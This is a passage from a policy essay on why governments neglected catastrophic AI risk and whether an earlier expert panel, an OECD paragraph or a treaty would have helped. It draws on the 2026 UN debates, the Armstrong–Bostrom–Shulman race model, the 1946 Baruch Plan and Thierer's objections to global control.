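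A day later Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "globalist" control of AI and that America would keep racing to lead (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that talks must rest on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). Insisting on consensus lets a government that doesn't want rules keep a veto without openly opposing them. China called for shared global governance, but it risked little by doing so because the United States was certain to refuse.

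At least in public, the companies were no longer the main obstacle. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for international standards and agreements, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading for controls on their own technology. But Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told ambassadors that the race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose to.

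In November several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call "lacks teeth", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Still, Macron was collecting signatures for AI safety less than two years after a summit in Paris at which it was out of favour.

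### Does 2023 show that rivalry can be overcome?

Rivalry between the United States and China may not be enough to explain why catastrophic risk stayed off the agenda, because the two countries later reached agreements on AI despite it. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when the United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons.

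In 2026, three days after Kratsios's speech, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

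Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected something like this. He wrote after Paris that a major incident might make AI risks more salient, and that Washington would accept cooperation more readily if it was confined to security. But the results are limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Trump was also open about the rivalry motive when he agreed to the channel. He said he was wary of further safeguards because he wanted America to keep its lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

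Rivalry seems to limit what governments will promise much more than what they will discuss. In late 2023 France joined a declaration about catastrophic harm while opposing binding rules on the models that might cause it, because only the rules threatened Mistral. Before 2023, however, it was mostly discussion that was missing, and rival governments have since discussed the risk quite easily.

The reported American demand in Paris is the main exception, since it concerned a few words in a non-binding statement. By 2025 those words were tied to policies, including safety institutes, tests before release and proposals for licences. In 2018 a sentence about existential risk from AI would have led to none of these, so a government intent on winning the AI race had much less reason to remove it.

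## Would earlier attention have helped or backfired?

The case for earlier attention to catastrophic AI risk depends on what governments would have done. A sentence about the risk in 2018 would have protected nobody if it had led to no policies, but governments could have done more than write a sentence.

The smallest step would have been for the OECD to add a paragraph to its 2019 principles asking governments to watch for AI systems that people might be unable to stop and to fund research on controlling them. The White House had recommended something similar in 2016. Governments could instead have agreed in 2018 to set up a standing panel of experts to report every year on how capable AI was becoming and how it might cause a catastrophe. The most ambitious step would have been to start talks in 2020 on a treaty to limit the most powerful systems.

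### How much time governments would have gained

Frightened governments can set up an international body quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy in December 1945, four months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The General Assembly authorised it in January. A lasting but much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, was not set up until 1957, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

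| Body | Starting point | Set up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, August 1945 | January 1946 | 5 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months |
| UN advisory body on AI | UN roadmap, 2020 | October 2023 | About 3 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | American plan for atomic energy, June 1946 | 1957 | About 11 years |

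Nothing like Hiroshima had happened with AI by 2018, so the two AI bodies are the better guide. If governments had agreed to a panel that year and taken two or three years to set it up, it would have been working by 2021 and could have briefed ministers on ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Instead, ministers waited over two years for the first full International AI Safety Report and almost three for the UN's panel. Starting earlier would have given them roughly two to three more years of organised advice when they most wanted it.

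A panel might also have noticed GPT-3 in 2020, because it would have been somebody's job to ask why the larger versions kept getting better. Institutions tend to miss such trends. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. AI experts could have made the same mistake, but an annual report would have made their forecasts public, so others could check them.

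An early treaty would have had fewer companies to cover. In *Taking control*, a set of proposals for the Bletchley summit, Miotti (2025) argued that conditions favoured regulation because only a few companies could build the most advanced AI and the hardware was expensive and concentrated in a few places, though he warned that this might not last. He wanted governments to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives about a third of that figure for its largest model, so in 2020 the cap would have forced no company to withdraw a product.

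Early texts also shape later ones. The G20, which includes China, adopted the OECD's principles within three weeks, so a paragraph on loss of control would probably have reached China almost at once, though governments could have copied it without acting on it. Stix and Maas warned in 2021 of a "closing window of opportunity", after which people's ideas about AI, and the interests of those who profit from it, would be harder to change.

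### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that people can easily change a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change is slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, a city could have kept cars out of its centre with a single by-law, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or traffic jams. By 1960 people knew about both, but thousands of families had bought houses they could reach only by car.

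*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to change partly because groups form around it and want to keep it. France fits this pattern well, since it turned against binding rules in the EU's AI Act once it had Mistral to protect.

Acting early also risks regulating the wrong thing. In 2018 some of the most famous AI systems were game players such as AlphaGo. Diplomats who drafted a treaty with those in mind might have limited machines that learn by playing against themselves and ignored programs that predict text. The European Commission made a comparable mistake when it built its proposal for the AI Act around particular uses. Negotiators took more than two and a half years to agree on a fix, even though the law was still a draft. Amending a treaty in force would probably have taken longer.

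Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma rather than concluding that control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, avoid relying on any one technology and choose measures they could later correct. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work, including these remedies.

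By that test, the OECD paragraph and the expert panel do well. The OECD changed its definition of AI four years after adopting it, with little trouble, and a panel can revise its conclusions every year. A treaty does badly because its members must agree on every change.

However, people can only correct mistakes they survive. For this reason, Bostrom has argued that trial and error is the wrong approach to existential risks. Collingridge's advice is therefore a better guide to writing rules for AI than to deciding whether to build a system that people might not be able to switch off.

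### A race in which teams give up safety for speed

Warning governments about superintelligence might have made them want to build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the race that could follow.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

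Armstrong and colleagues modeled teams that each value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (*e* = 1), the maximum capability is 2, and the teams' randomly assigned capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, because the extra risk of disaster from cutting corners would cancel out the better chance of winning. The stronger team then wins without a disaster.

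If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that capability: 0.75 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one. The stronger team still wins, now with a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can win only by keeping its safety level down to the size of its lead, 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%.

Those figures are for one draw. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk over all possible draws:

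| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, skill matters less, so a team gains more by cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely in every row. This counts against a panel that publishes how far each country has got. It also counts against treaty inspections, if the treaty then collapses and leaves each side knowing exactly how close its rival is.

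But everyone in the model knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, and ministers in 2018 did not. A team that wrongly believes its AI cannot cause a disaster has no reason to take precautions, so teaching it about the danger should reduce the risk. An expert panel could have concentrated on explaining the danger without ranking which teams were ahead.

Companies were also learning about their own capabilities without diplomatic help. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case in which no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because no one could tell how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws later gave companies a much better idea of the difficulty.

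Earlier attention could have changed the other numbers in either direction. If three more governments had started national projects after a warning, there would have been more teams and usually more danger. If regular talks had built trust, enmity would have fallen. Armstrong and colleagues recommended trust-building, joint projects and agreements that would let teams take more precautions than they could manage alone. The model leaves out such agreements. It also treats capability as pure luck, so a government can't raise it by spending more, and it assumes that the race has a single winner. The percentages therefore illustrate how a race could go wrong and are not forecasts.

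Earlier attention to catastrophic risk would also have been unlikely to start an AI race, because one was already under way. China and the United States had both announced plans to lead the world in AI before the OECD adopted its principles, so neither would have learned that AI was valuable from a paragraph on catastrophic risk in those principles. Treaty talks would have carried more risk of fuelling the race, because each delegation would have had to explain to its defence ministry why this technology was important enough to limit.

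### The attempt to control atomic energy in 1946

Governments have tried to negotiate limits on a new and possibly catastrophic technology before. In March 1946 a group of American experts, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would supply countries with "denatured" fuel for power stations, which people at the time believed nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that no such fuel is technically possible, so even the people who had just built the bomb based part of their plan on a technical mistake.

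Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to survey Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything important. Within days the Soviet Union proposed a ban that would have required countries to destroy their atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

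The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on nuclear bombs throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The Baruch Plan talks failed, but there is little sign that they made the nuclear arms race worse. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 in response to Hiroshima, months before Baruch presented the plan. American officials worried that talks would reveal secrets or slow their own programme, and those risks were real. But if AI follows the same pattern, an impressive AI system will do far more to start a race than diplomatic warnings will.

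Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the 1946 Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union were in conflict over Europe and Iran, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet bombing targets. Agreement on AI in 2020 might have been easier in one respect, since Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than in 1946. It would have been harder in other respects, because private companies were building AI and it was already useful across the economy. Governments had also listened to radical ideas in 1946 because of the bomb and a terrible war, and AI had caused no comparable shock by 2020.

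The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted negotiations to start even earlier. In 1944 he urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks before anyone had tested one. His proposal is closer to what earlier attention to AI would have meant, but Roosevelt did not follow his advice, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

A more encouraging case comes from biology. In the 1970s, scientists worried that recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might create new infectious diseases. In 1975 they met with lawyers at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards without a treaty. Stix and Maas report that many people consider the conference a landmark, and that its openness helped policymakers discuss the technology sensibly. However, biologists could set rules for their own laboratories, while AI researchers in 2018 often worked for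 competing companies.

### Thierer's case against global control

Adam Thierer, of the American think tank R Street, doubts that a treaty on AI could ever work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that governments will not limit their computing power while rivals expand theirs. The British government published an AI plan meant "to turbocharge growth" on the same day in March 2023 that the Future of Life Institute released its call for a pause.

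Thierer also thinks computing power would be much harder to inspect than uranium, which is rare and has few uses. Computing power is easy to get, and nearly all its uses are harmless. Even where inspection is possible, governments cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and immediately began developing them in secret on a massive scale. Catching every violation would take worldwide surveillance, which he considers a disaster in its own right.

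Most of this is fair, but enforcing a treaty would not require monitoring everyone with a computer, because companies train the most powerful models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a laptop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate these chips, check that nobody is using them for a large training run and confirm that the results of safety tests are genuine. Rivals have accepted inspectors before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than 50 years.

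This reply gets weaker as training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, because inspectors then have to look for smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that hidden computers would be the first thing inspectors could no longer find. Negotiators in 2020 would also have lacked all three of these studies, so they would have known much less about how to check for cheating.

Thierer's objections hardly apply to an expert panel or a paragraph of principles. He thinks continuous international dialogue may be the most important response to AI risks, and he supports non-binding norms. He and people who fear extinction could have agreed on these smaller steps.

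### Why a panel looks like the best choice

The OECD paragraph would have been the easiest to get and probably the least useful. Treaty talks in 2020 could have done the most good, but they would most likely have stalled, as the talks on autonomous weapons did for years.

A panel could have told governments something they did not know about catastrophic AI risk, but only if its mandate had named that risk and some of its members had taken it seriously. Governments gathered AI experts in those years, in the EU's expert group and the Global Partnership on AI, but told neither group to study catastrophic risk, and neither made it a priority. A panel with a general instruction to study AI would probably not have made it a priority either.

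A panel of mainstream researchers in 2018 might still have done harm by making advanced AI seem too distant. That error would have been more likely than a false alarm like Good's guess of 1978, which is what people who worry about failed predictions usually imagine. The typical researcher in 2018 thought that machines able to outdo people at everything were decades away, and ministers could have quoted an official estimate like that for years as a reason to do nothing.

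Annual reports would have limited the damage from a bad forecast. If the panel had underestimated progress on the MATH test as badly as Steinhardt's forecasters did, its members would have had to explain the error within a year to the governments that appointed them.

Panels cost little, and governments can ignore or correct a panel's mistakes, so this one would quite likely have done more good than harm. It is much less certain that it would have changed what governments did. In February 2025 they had a detailed scientific report on the dangers and still left most of those dangers out of the Paris statement.

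But that report came late. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that campaigners attempted more than the policy window after ChatGPT allowed. A panel already at work in 2022 could have delivered its findings in early 2023, when ministers were looking for advice and before Mistral existed or DeepSeek had alarmed Washington.
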